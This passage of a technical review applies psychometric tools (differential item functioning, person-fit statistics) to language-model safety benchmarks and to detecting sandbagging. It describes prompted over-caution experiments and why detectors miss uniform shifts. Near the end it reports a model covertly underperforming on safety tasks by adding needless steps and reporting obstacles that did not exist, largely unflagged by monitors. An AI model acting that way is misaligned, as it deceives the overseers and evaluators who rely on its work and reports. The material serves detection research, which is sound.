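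Native speakers rated all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They judged 40 poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, although Deng and colleagues had aimed for a pass rate above 97% when they checked a sample. Across all prompts, translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ. Bad translations can still produce extreme values, even though there are too few of them to produce a strong correlation. Six of the 50 most extreme gaps involved severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

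Accurate translations can also change what a prompt means to its reader. The native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translation scores and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. For example, one Bengali prompt asks for a person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. The sample is small, and the researchers treat these mismatches as a plausible contributor to the largest gaps.

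### How stable the gaps are

Estimates of τ from two halves of the data correlated at 0.90. Estimates from separate sets of runs correlated at 0.89, but the same models produced all those runs, so this doesn't show that other models would have the same gaps.

The 61 configurations come from 16 models, so they don't add much independent evidence. Two settings of the same model differed in θ by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.47 for different models with similar unsafe rates. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and English was still the least safe language for six of them.

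A better test of the gaps is to hide one model family and predict its replies using gaps estimated from the other four. Including τ improved the predictions for every family. On average, the chance that a random safe reply had a higher predicted probability of being safe than a random unsafe one rose from 81% to 83%, so the gaps carry over between developers to some extent. But simply looking up each prompt's safe rate in each language did better, at 86%.

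The list of extreme prompts depends partly on the reference language. The researchers refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference and listed the 100 largest gaps each time. Two of these lists typically shared about 55 entries, far more than chance would produce but not enough to treat the exact list as settled.

AI judges are another source of error. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a test of two models in ten languages, used human annotators to check its AI judge. In the MultiJail study, two people each graded 300 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2's safe-or-unsafe verdict 93% and 97% of the time, though this was only 30 replies per language. Claude and Gemini also regraded a larger sample. Disagreement among the three AI judges was only weakly related to the size of τ, but it was 18% for the 100 most extreme gaps and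 10% for the rest, so it is worth reading the replies before acting on a large gap.

### Why safety looks one-dimensional here

The researchers ran a factor analysis on results in 18 harm categories and concluded that safety is mainly one-dimensional, meaning that models strict about one kind of harm tend to be strict about the others. After accounting for overall ability, prompts within a category were barely more correlated than prompts from different categories (0.027 against 0.004). The hardest categories still varied considerably between configurations.

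This seems to conflict with the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found and the several abilities that Stewart and colleagues found on HarmBench. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. MultiJail has no set of harmless requests to test for over-refusal, no truthfulness questions and no copyright category, the kinds of item that separated most clearly in the other studies. It also lacks HarmBench's long scenarios, since most of its prompts are the opening sentence of a dialogue. The results agree better where the material is more alike. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are strongly correlated, and Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench's subjects other than copyright often correlate at 0.65 to 0.85.

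Scoring may also contribute. Stewart and colleagues count a reply as a pass only if both HELM judges give it full marks, while the MultiJail rubric also labels a refusal with some general, non-actionable information as safe. If models add such information more often on some kinds of prompt than others, the stricter rule could create an extra dimension that would not appear under the MultiJail rubric. The effect is probably small, because most MultiJail replies received the highest or lowest grade.

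The set of models tested could make safety look simpler than it is. In each harm category, between 87% and 98% of replies were safe, and Grok models without reasoning were much less safe than most of the others. One less safe family can make scores in all the categories rise and fall together. Sixteen models are also too few to detect a weak second factor reliably, whereas Stewart and colleagues had 81 and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 134. Giving HarmBench's copyright and contextual prompts to the same 16 models, with the same judge, would help show whether the single dimension comes from the prompts or from the set of models.

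## Whether flagged items replicate and what explains them

Stewart and colleagues found their 13 HarmBench flags by searching 398 items for the largest differences between two small groups of models. Such a search tends to select items where chance exaggerated the difference. To find out which flags are real, an analyst needs to test them again on models not used in the search.

Suppose that 40 of the 398 items have real DIF and that a test at the 5% level detects half of them. The test flags those 20 items and about 18 of the 358 others, so only about half of the flags are correct. If the analyst repeats the test on new models, about 10 of the 20 correct flags should recur, but only about one of the 18 false ones. More than 90% of the items flagged twice therefore have real DIF, although the retest also drops half of the correct flags.

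Flags on human tests often fail to recur, even with much larger groups. *The Reliability of Six Item Bias Indices* (Hoover and Kolen, 1984) compared random samples of fifth-graders who had taken the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills. With 200 minority and 200 majority pupils, the indices were fairly unreliable from one sample to the next. *Mood Instability and Irritability as Core Symptoms of Major Depression* tested a list of symptoms for gender DIF in two samples of 500 people and flagged none in one sample but irritability in the other.

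An analyst could retest the flagged HarmBench items on OpenAI and Anthropic models released after November 2025, when the HELM data end. Testing only 13 items instead of 398 would lower the gap needed for significance after a Bonferroni correction from 3.7 logits to about 2.8, if the groups were the same size. An easier check is to count how many of the 13 differences keep their direction. If the items were independent, 10 or more would do so by chance about 5% of the time. They are only roughly independent, because the same models answer all of them. If the flags disappeared, the analyst could not tell whether they had been false or the developers had changed their training.

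If an item were flagged again on a retest, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but judge error would still be possible. A judge that misreads one developer's style of reply will probably also misread replies from that developer's new models.

### Replication on capability benchmarks

The strongest evidence on replication comes from capability benchmarks, where item-level results exist for thousands of models. Zheng and Yang (2026) analysed five of these benchmarks in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, starting with 1,823 to 5,000 models on each. They kept only models whose names placed them in the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Phi family, with at most five models per family from each owner (the account that uploaded the model). They then split the owners into two halves and estimated the family effects separately in each.

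Their equation for the log odds that a model passes an item is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = η + b + δ

Here η is the contribution of the model's estimated abilities, b is the item's easiness (the reverse of difficulty), and δ is the effect of the model's family on this item. The five family effects on an item must sum to zero. If Phi models are 1 logit worse on an item than equally able models from the other four families, δ is −0.8 for Phi and 0.2 for each of the others. Zheng and Yang measure an item's DIF as the largest family effect minus the smallest, which is 1 logit in this example.

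To estimate η, they compressed the response matrix into 8 to 128 dimensions without using the family labels. Even this adjustment may be incomplete, because five of the ten fits predicted best with the largest number of dimensions allowed.

The table compares the two halves. The correlation is the median across the five families, after adjusting for each item's subject and easiness.

| Benchmark | Correlation of family effects | Items in the top fifth for DIF in one half that are also in the top fifth in the other | Shared top items that favour the same family |
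|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.41 | 31.5% | 56% |
| BBH | 0.59 | 36.1% | 73% |
| MMLU | 0.50 | 38.5% | 72% |
| HellaSwag | 0.31 | 37.4% | 44% |
| WinoGrande | 0.47 | 38.5% | 66% |

By chance, the correlations would be about 0 and the overlap about 20%. All 15 results in the table were higher than in any of 500 random reshufflings of the items.

Family differences on items therefore replicate on all five benchmarks, but a flag on a single item is not dependable. Between 61% and 69% of the items with the most DIF in one half of the owners fell outside the top fifth in the other half, though some will have narrowly missed the cut-off. Estimates from all the owners would be more reliable than estimates from either half. A standard formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts the correlations of 0.31 and 0.59 between halves into reliabilities of about 0.47 and 0.74 for the full pool.

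Differences on groups of items replicated much better. MMLU-Pro, BBH and MMLU are divided into subjects or tasks. For each family, Zheng and Yang picked the two groups with the most positive effects and the two with the most negative effects in one half. In 58 of 60 cases, the effect had the same sign in the other half.

The split keeps each owner's models in one half, but owners in different halves can upload fine-tuned copies of the same Llama model. A quirk of that parent model would then appear in both halves and look like a stable trait of the Llama family. A stricter test would put all descendants of a parent model in the same half.

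These percentages can't be applied directly to safety benchmarks, which have far fewer models and often rely on an AI judge instead of an answer key. The method of splitting the models can still be used if there are enough of them. A developer difference across a group of prompts, such as all of a benchmark's cybercrime prompts, is probably also more likely to replicate than a difference on a single prompt. The closest result on safety items concerns languages instead of developers. In MultiJail, gaps between languages helped predict the replies of model families left out of the fit.

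### Effects on model rankings

Zheng and Yang also tested whether these items affect rankings. Within each subject and band of easiness, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF, weighted so that each subject and band kept its original weight. They chose the items using half of the owners and ranked the models of the other half. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size and composition.

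The overall rankings changed little. Between 2.5% and 4.2% of pairs of models from different families swapped places. Pairs whose full scores were within one percentage point of each other swapped much more often.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed with low-DIF items | Reversed with random items | Excess, in points | Excess with another estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 | 23.1 |
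| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 | 2.7 |

If the new order were unrelated to the old one, half of the pairs would reverse, so the order of near-tied models on MMLU-Pro is close to random. The excess on the first four benchmarks persisted under nine changes to the model pool, such as leaving out each family in turn. It was still 14 to 24 points when the random subsets matched the low-DIF items in how well they separated strong from weak models.

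For the last column, Zheng and Yang estimated η differently, by fitting it directly to the passes and failures. With this estimate, the excess is smaller on all four benchmarks and less than half as large on BBH and MMLU. The excess therefore seems fairly well established, but its size depends on the method. Zheng and Yang did not repeat the comparison of the two halves with this estimator.

Differences between families also don't explain all of the excess. Near-tied models from the same family reversed order about 10 points more often with the low-DIF items than with random ones. Models from different families showed an extra effect of 7 to 18 points.

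DIF can replicate without affecting rankings, as it does on WinoGrande. Family effects there correlate at 0.47 between halves, but removing the items with the most DIF reverses no more near-ties than removing random items does. This may be partly because WinoGrande has only 1,267 items, so removing even a random half reverses a third of the near-ties.

These results don't show that the low-DIF rankings are more accurate. No model family gained consistently from them. The same Gemma models, for example, rose by 2.0 points on MMLU and fell by 0.5 on HellaSwag. On a safety benchmark, removing flagged items could also remove the prompts that expose a real weakness. Keeping the items and not ranking nearly tied models is safer, since a gap of one percentage point on HarmBench is only four prompts.

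### What flagged items have in common

Zheng and Yang examined whether the content of the items explained their DIF. From each benchmark, they took 50 items with high DIF in both halves and paired each with an item of similar difficulty from the same subject that did not have high DIF in either half. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, labelled all 500 items for ten features, such as quantitative reasoning, negation and wordplay, with no indication of which items had high DIF.

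No feature met the criteria for an explanation, which required a significant difference of at least eight percentage points, in the same direction, in both annotators' labels. The largest difference was in spatial or temporal reasoning, which GPT-5.5 labeled 9.6 points less often in the high-DIF items. The difference was 0.8 points in GPT-5.4's labels, and neither result was significant.

This is reasonable evidence against a simple explanation such as "Llama models struggle with negation". It does not rule out a narrower one, because the features were broad and nobody checked the labels against those of human experts. In a larger study of human tests, *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) trained language models to predict gender DIF from the text of 42,176 school test items, then looked for the words that drove the predictions. Zheng and Yang cite this study for the warning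 that such words may simply mark a topic the test is meant to cover.

The explanation may also lie outside the text of the question. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,348 models on BBH. Their method extends the Rasch model by placing models and items on a map, where a model does better on items close to it. On several tasks, the items clustered by correct answer. In Web of Lies, which consists of puzzles about who is telling the truth, one model got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Another did the reverse. Such a difference looks like DIF, but it probably reflects a tendency to give one answer more than skill at the puzzles. None of the ten features in the content audit recorded which answer was correct.

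The scoring method contributed to this pattern. In a separate experiment with 18 models and four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same but changed which text they scored. When they compared the probabilities of option labels, such as "(A)", items clustered more by correct answer than when they compared the probabilities of the full answers. The increase was modest, 0.06 to 0.09 on a scale where 1 means perfect clustering.

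They also tried to correct for the effect statistically, but the correction made the ranking from label scoring agree less well with the ranking from full answers shown without labels. The correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.88 among 17 of the models. If scoring may be the cause of a flag, it is therefore better to rescore the replies than to adjust the old scores.

### Experts' explanations of human-chatbot differences

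Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, got a more specific explanation by asking subject experts. They compared chatbots with people on two multiple-choice tests: a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 school students, and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times. The researchers matched chatbots and people by their scores on the other questions and flagged ten questions on each test using logistic regression.

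Two chemistry experts then described eight of the flagged chemistry questions. The chatbots did better than equally able students on questions that required applying formal rules, such as tracking a solution's concentration through several steps. They did worse on questions that depended on diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. In one question, gas volumes "were measured under the same conditions", a hint that students could compare the volumes directly. The students answered it correctly 78% of the time and the chatbots 37%.

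These explanations are plausible, but the design makes them hard to test. The experts knew which group each question favoured before they explained why, and they did not examine any unflagged questions, many of which may also have diagrams or subtle wording. Roth, Oliveri and colleagues (2013) used a better design to study a test in English and French. Their experts thought aloud while comparing 20 items with DIF and 20 without.

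Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false flags by replacing the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam in any run. Three chemistry questions were flagged in more than 10% of runs, and all three correlated only weakly with the rest of the test. The researchers therefore recommend ignoring flags on questions whose correlation with the rest of the test is below 0.2.

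This check is too lenient because the chatbot results came from only six models, while the students were independent of one another. A stricter test would replace the chatbots with six students and copy each student's answers 20 times with small variations.

The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged all 20 of the same questions, but the published tables show the two methods giving opposite directions for every one. The Mantel-Haenszel table lists one question as a chatbot disadvantage, although the chatbots scored 98% on it and the students 48%. The researchers treat the opposite directions as disagreement between the methods, but a reversed sign is a more likely explanation.

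The experts may have found more than the content audit did because people and chatbots differ more than Llama and Qwen models do. But the audit had safeguards that the experts' review lacked, so the difference in their results does not show that experts are better at explaining flags. A sensible design for safety items would give experts a mix of flagged and unflagged prompts with the models' replies, but hide the flags and the developers' names.

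### Rival causes of a flag on a safety item

The right response to a flag depends on its cause. A developer should fix a real weakness in its models, while the benchmark's maintainers should fix a bad prompt or a biased judge. The table lists six possible causes and a test for each.

| Possible cause | Follow-up test | Result that would support it | Tests run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Have people or other judges rescore the stored replies | The gap shrinks or disappears | On MultiJail's language gaps, but not on HarmBench's flags |
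| Wording | Rewrite the request in several ways | The gap depends on a particular phrase | In part, through native speakers' review of MultiJail translations |
| Memorisation | Write new variants after the models' training | The favoured models do unusually well only on the original | Not on flagged safety items |
| Refusal policy | Write new requests on the same topic, both harmful and harmless | The gap recurs across the topic | In part, by matching within HarmBench's prompt types |
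| Training data | Change the most influential training examples and retrain | The gap changes | On averages over safety benchmarks, but not on flagged items |
| Deliberate underperformance | Remove signs that the model is being tested | The model's results change | Not on flagged safety items |

Scoring is the natural thing to check first, because rescoring needs no new replies and a lenient judge can create DIF between groups that behave identically. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the HarmBench flags could differ under the benchmark's original scoring.

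Rewriting the prompt helps to separate the next three causes. Suppose one developer's models refuse a request about disabling a car alarm much less often than equally strict models from another developer. If the gap persists when the analyst rewords the request and asks about other ways to steal a car, the developers probably treat the topic differently. If the gap disappears in most rewordings, the cause is more likely wording or memorisation. The analyst can tell these apart by putting the suspected phrase into other requests. A wording effect should reappear there, while memorisation should affect only the original prompt.

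*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends three other ways to detect memorisation: withheld versions of a benchmark, items written after the training data were collected, and membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Memorising a prompt is different from memorising the songs and books that HarmBench's copyright prompts ask for.

There is good evidence that models from different developers handle the same requests differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from four developers on more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following an instruction and giving sound business advice. More than 70,000 of these produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility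 first, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

However, reading a developer's published policy won't always settle whether a gap is intended. Zhang and colleagues had three AI models judge whether replies from five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's own specification. Where the five models disagreed most, the judges found a problem with all five replies 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed least. Any two judges agreed on only about 70% of the replies, partly because they interpreted the specification differently.

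Refusals of harmless requests help show whether a developer has its models avoid a whole topic or trains them to recognise harmful intent, because only the first policy should make them refuse more harmless questions about that topic. The analyst also needs to measure compliance with harmful requests, because one rate does not reliably predict the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the two across 21 models. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a much stronger trade-off in a larger pool of models. The difference may arise because several of the 21 models almost never complied with harmful requests, which leaves little variation to correlate.

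The HarmBench results are only indirect evidence about policy. Matching within prompt types removed nearly all of the family-wise flags, but either different policies on copyrighted text or different memorised texts could explain this. Repeating the DIF tests without the copyright prompts would help show whether those prompts account for the flags, but Stewart and colleagues did not do this.

A refusal policy usually takes effect through training examples, so policy and training data are not fully separate causes. It is more useful to distinguish gaps the developer intended from gaps that arose by accident, for example because the developer's refusal examples included nothing like the flagged prompt. Training-data attribution, which estimates how much each example influences a model's behaviour, could help find accidental gaps. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) evaluates it on nine safety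 benchmarks, including HarmBench and WMDP, but its main safety result is an average across all nine. Researchers could apply the same method to a flagged item on an open model with public training data. Outsiders can't apply it to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models because they don't have the training data.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is unlikely to explain why a refusal item is flagged in a comparison between developers, because many models from one developer would have to deliberately look unsafe on the same prompt. It is more plausible on hazardous-knowledge questions, where a model gets a better safety score by hiding what it knows. It is also more plausible when the unexpected results come from a single model.

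## When a single model does unexpectedly badly on safety items

An analyst can't test a single model for differential item functioning (DIF). A DIF test compares an item's difficulty in two groups, and one model gives only one pass or fail per item, which isn't enough to estimate difficulty. Repeated runs don't fix this, because only results from other models can show whether this one fails an unusual number of items.

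The alternative is to take the item difficulties from the pool, estimate the model's ability on the same scale, and compare its results with the probabilities the fitted curves predict.

### Residuals on items and topics

The simplest comparison is the residual, which is the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) minus the chance of a pass. If a model has a 95% chance of refusing a request but complies, the residual is −0.95. One such failure is weak evidence by itself, because a model with a 95% chance of passing each of 196 items should fail about ten.

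Residuals tell us more when the analyst adds them up over a set of items chosen in advance, such as a topic. Psychometricians call a gap of this kind differential person functioning, the subject of a dissertation by Perkins (2013), *Differential Person Functioning*. DIF compares groups of test-takers on one item, while differential person functioning compares groups of items for one test-taker. Winsteps' *DIF*, a page of the software manual, gives a first approximation of its size in logits:

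size = Σ(X − P) / ΣP(1 − P)

Suppose a model's ability predicts a 70% chance of refusing each of 20 cybercrime prompts, but it refuses only 8. If X is the result on an item (1 for a pass, here a refusal) and P is the predicted chance of a pass, the residuals X − P sum to 8 − 14 = −6 and the variances P(1 − P) sum to 4.2. Dividing −6 by 4.2 shows that the model is about 1.4 logits laxer on cybercrime than its ability predicts. (An exact calculation gives 1.25.) The standard error is about 0.49, so the gap is significant if the analyst planned to test only this topic. Testing all seven HarmBench topics would require a stricter threshold.

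The analyst can find the items responsible by drawing a KIDMAP, a chart that sorts one test-taker's results into easier items passed, easier items failed, harder items passed and harder items failed. *KIDMAP, a web based system for gathering patients' feedback on their doctors* describes the method. On a refusal benchmark, the easier items that the model failed are the ones to read first.

### The standardised log-likelihood

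Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a test-taker's whole pattern of passes and failures is, without naming a topic in advance. A crude version counts Guttman errors, which are pairs of items where the test-taker fails the easier one and passes the harder one. The most popular version based on item response theory is l_z, which Drasgow, Levine and Williams proposed in 1985. It takes the log-likelihood of the pattern (the logarithm of its probability), subtracts the value expected at the test-taker's ability, and divides by the standard deviation. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes it as

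l_z = Σ(X − P)w / √Σw²P(1 − P), where w = ln(P / (1 − P))

The weight w is positive for items the model will probably pass and negative for items it will probably fail. An unexpected result therefore always lowers l_z. An item the model has a 50% chance of passing has a weight of zero, because neither result would be surprising.

Suppose a model has chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 on four items. The table compares two ways of passing two of them.

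| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass, P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Weight, w | 2.20 | 1.39 | −0.41 | −1.39 | |
| (X − P)w if the model passes only items 1 and 2 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| (X − P)w if the model passes only items 3 and 4 | −1.98 | −1.11 | −0.24 | −1.11 | −4.44 |
| w²P(1 − P) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 1.09 |

Dividing by √1.09, or 1.044, gives an l_z of about +0.90 for the first pattern and −4.25 for the second. Both patterns have a total score of 50%, so the difference in l_z comes only from which items were answered correctly.

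This example shows the arithmetic, but four items are too few to judge a model. On a long test with a known ability, l_z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value of −4.25 or lower would occur about once in 90,000 times. But with these four items, the second pattern has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 1 in 625.

Real analyses also have to estimate ability from the same responses, which makes l_z vary less than the standard normal distribution implies. If a strict model fails some easy items, its estimated ability falls and the failures look less surprising. For Rasch items and the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of ability, the correction that Sinharay derives reduces the variance under the root to

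Σw²P(1 − P) − (ΣwP(1 − P))² / ΣP(1 − P)

In the four-item example, this makes almost no difference because easy and hard items balance. It matters much more on refusal benchmarks, where most items are easy for most models. If a model has a 95% chance on half the items and a 70% chance on the rest, the variance falls by about 70%. The usual cut-off of −1.645 would then flag only about 0.1% of ordinary test-takers instead of the intended 5%. Dividing by the corrected standard deviation gives l_z*, which follows the standard normal distribution on long tests.

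The correction does not help if the item parameters are wrong. "A Two-Step Method Based on lz*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents" (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) cites earlier work in which l_z* caught 96% of careless test-takers when they made up 10% of the pool, but 76% when they made up 30%, because their answers had distorted the item parameters. Similarly, if many models in a pool behaved unusually on the same items, that behaviour would start to look normal.

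### Models instructed to be extra cautious

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit on safety items in a controlled experiment, using the item parameters from their larger study. They took the 196 usable standard prompts from HarmBench and added a system prompt telling the model that it was being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. The instruction applied to every item in some runs (uniform), only to the model's weakest harm category in others (targeted), and only when a trigger phrase appeared in the rest (triggered). They worded it plainly, as a persona, or with an incentive.

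The detector received only the responses and the item parameters, with no labels showing which runs had the instruction and no normal run of the same model for comparison. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, the 10th percentile among 171 models run without the instruction. Setting the cut-off from real models avoids most of the problem with assuming that l_z follows a standard normal distribution, whose 10th percentile is −1.28.

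| Where the instruction applied | Plain | Persona | Incentive | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest harm category | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| Items with the trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every item | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

Person-fit flagged at least 80% of the selective runs under every wording. It missed most of the uniform runs, and under the plain and persona wordings it flagged only 4 of 21, not much more than the 10% expected among ordinary models. Shortening the test to 100 items hardly changed the results for the plain wording, where person-fit flagged all 11 selective runs and 1 of 11 uniform runs.

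These are large effects, but each rate comes from only 10 or 11 runs. A result of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. Also, the 10% false-positive rate is for the whole pool, and the models chosen for the experiment may have had a higher or lower rate before being given any instructions.

In this experiment, "sandbagging" meant refusing more harmful requests than usual, which raised the models' safety scores, rather than hiding a capability. The results are relevant to a model that behaves more safely in tests than in use. They are less direct evidence about a model that does unexpectedly badly on safety items, or one that hides hazardous knowledge on WMDP. The same formula applies to those cases because l_z is sensitive to unexpected failures as well as unexpected passes, but the detection rates could be quite different.

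A 10% false-positive rate is also too high to justify an accusation of sandbagging. If one model in 100 sandbags selectively and the test catches 90% of such models, an evaluator who screens 100 models should expect about ten false flags and one correct flag. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the 10% as a policy choice about how many ordinary models an auditor is willing to re-examine. A stricter cut-off is hard to set with this pool, because the lowest 1% of 171 models is only one or two models.

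### Uniform shifts and earlier ability estimates

Person-fit misses uniform caution because it compares each response pattern with what is expected at the model's estimated ability. If an instruction raises a model's log odds of refusal by 1.7 on every item, the model has the same chance of refusing each item as one that was 1.7 logits stricter to begin with. The software therefore assigns it the higher ability, and the pattern is not flagged as unusual. Even a model that refuses all 196 requests is not flagged, because it has no unexpected failures.

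In the Rasch model, the total score determines the ability estimate, so there is no residual for the test as a whole. Humphry and Montuoro, in *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests*, propose comparing subsets of items instead. This comparison can reveal a shift on one topic, but it can't reveal an equal shift on all topics, and neither can a DIF test that matches models on refusal scores.

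The incentive wording is the exception, with 7 of 10 uniform runs flagged. Although the instruction applied to all items, it may have increased caution more on some than on others.

The missing comparison is with an earlier estimate of the model's ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items and flagged the run if the estimate had changed by more than the smallest difference a 40-item test can detect. Uniform caution raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits, which would raise the chance of refusal from 50% to 84% on an item with a discrimination of 1. Selective caution raised it by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits.

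The ability check flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including every plain and persona run that person-fit had missed. Flagging a run when either test was positive caught 94% to 97% of runs, whether the caution was uniform, targeted or triggered. This rule can only raise the false-positive rate, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 90% and 97% for person-fit alone.

The earlier estimate must come from a time when the model behaved normally, because if the model was already overcautious then, the two estimates will agree. A change can also have an ordinary cause, such as a new version of the model behind the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a model's TruthfulQA results differed on 33.6% of items from those of two months earlier, whereas ordinary variation would explain about 2%. They concluded that the behaviour behind that model name had changed.

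Comparing individual responses can help identify such substitutions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses from 16 model services on 500 items each and matched them to stored responses, correctly identifying 13 of the 14 distinct models. The method needs a record of how often each model's repeated responses to the same item are scored differently, and that rate depends heavily on the judge. The median was 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer but 25% on TruthfulQA, where small differences in wording can push a reply across the scoring threshold.

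### Scores below chance on multiple-choice items

Multiple-choice questions allow a test that needs no model pool or earlier estimate. A model that doesn't know the answers should score about as well as it would by guessing. If it scores significantly worse, its choices must be related to the correct answers. One explanation is that it recognises the correct answers and avoids them. Clinicians use the same logic to detect patients who fake memory problems.

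Guessing on 100 four-option questions gives 25 correct answers on average, and 14 or fewer about 0.5% of the time. On WMDP, where a wrong answer counts as a pass, a pass rate well above 75% is suspicious.

The test rarely gives false alarms in clinical use, but it misses most people who fake, because few of them score below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, April 2026) tried it on three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini). Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then with an instruction to underperform. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the chance rate of 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

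Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before to 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it, and its economics score, for example, fell from 49% to 30%. But it mainly did this by choosing options E and F, whatever they contained. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

When instructed instead to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3.0%. Both models could therefore identify and avoid many correct answers, but they did not do so when given the general instruction to underperform. Llama did not score below chance under any instruction. For small models at least, a score above chance is poor evidence that a model is performing as well as it can.

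Cacioli suggests looking at the distribution of chosen letters instead. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama chose E for 51% of the questions when told to underperform, and for 50% after Cacioli rotated the options. Its accuracy was 72% when the correct answer was E and 4% when it was A. Llama repeated its letter on individual questions only 37% of the time, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for proof of a fixed preference for certain positions.

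Only one of the three models showed this pattern, and the false-positive rate is unknown. Models can also favour certain answers without being told to underperform, as happened with "Yes" and "No" on BBH's Web of Lies puzzles.

### Spontaneous underperformance by current models

In all these experiments, researchers told the models to change their behaviour. In a recent case, a model underperformed without such an instruction. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a report in which OpenAI describes its model adding unnecessary steps, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. Researchers noticed the problem in their daily work, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the affected sessions.

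OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, one framed as safety research and the other as capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

The pairs were necessary because the gap affected safety tasks in general. An evaluator who saw only the safety versions could have concluded that Astra was a weaker model, just as uniform caution looks like ordinary strictness in a person-fit analysis. *Propensities Please* (2026) explains the underlying difficulty, which is that sandbagging is underperformance relative to a capability the evaluator may not know. Its test also uses pairs, presenting data-analysis questions either plainly or with a note that they belong to a fictional dangerous-capability evaluation.

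Before using person-fit on current models, researchers would need to test it on models that underperform without being prompted to, including models trained to underperform. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that prompted models may be easier to catch. Cacioli points to a 2025 auditing exercise in which accuracy-based detection methods failed against models trained to underperform.

The items would also need to change, because GPT-5 already scores 0.98 on HarmBench. A similar model would fail only about four of 196 items, too few to form much of a pattern. Harder items would need difficulty estimates from current models, and agent tasks with many scoring criteria would need a version of the statistic that handles partial credit.

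The analysis would also have to allow for more than one ability, since a model may fit a single refusal scale badly only because of its developer's policy. The experiment limited this problem by using only HarmBench's standard prompts, which an audit of a whole safety suite could not do.

### Unusual patterns and intent

Person-fit statistics can show that a model's results are improbable under the fitted curves, but not why. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing, cheating and a different approach to the questions among the causes of misfit in human tests. A language model's misfit can also come from anything that can produce a DIF flag, such as a biased judge or an ambiguous prompt. According to *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, the person-fit statistic l_z is most sensitive to random answers, which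 need not involve any strategy.

Evaluators therefore need evidence beyond the pattern of passes and failures, such as the text of the replies, which may include a stated decision to hold back. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

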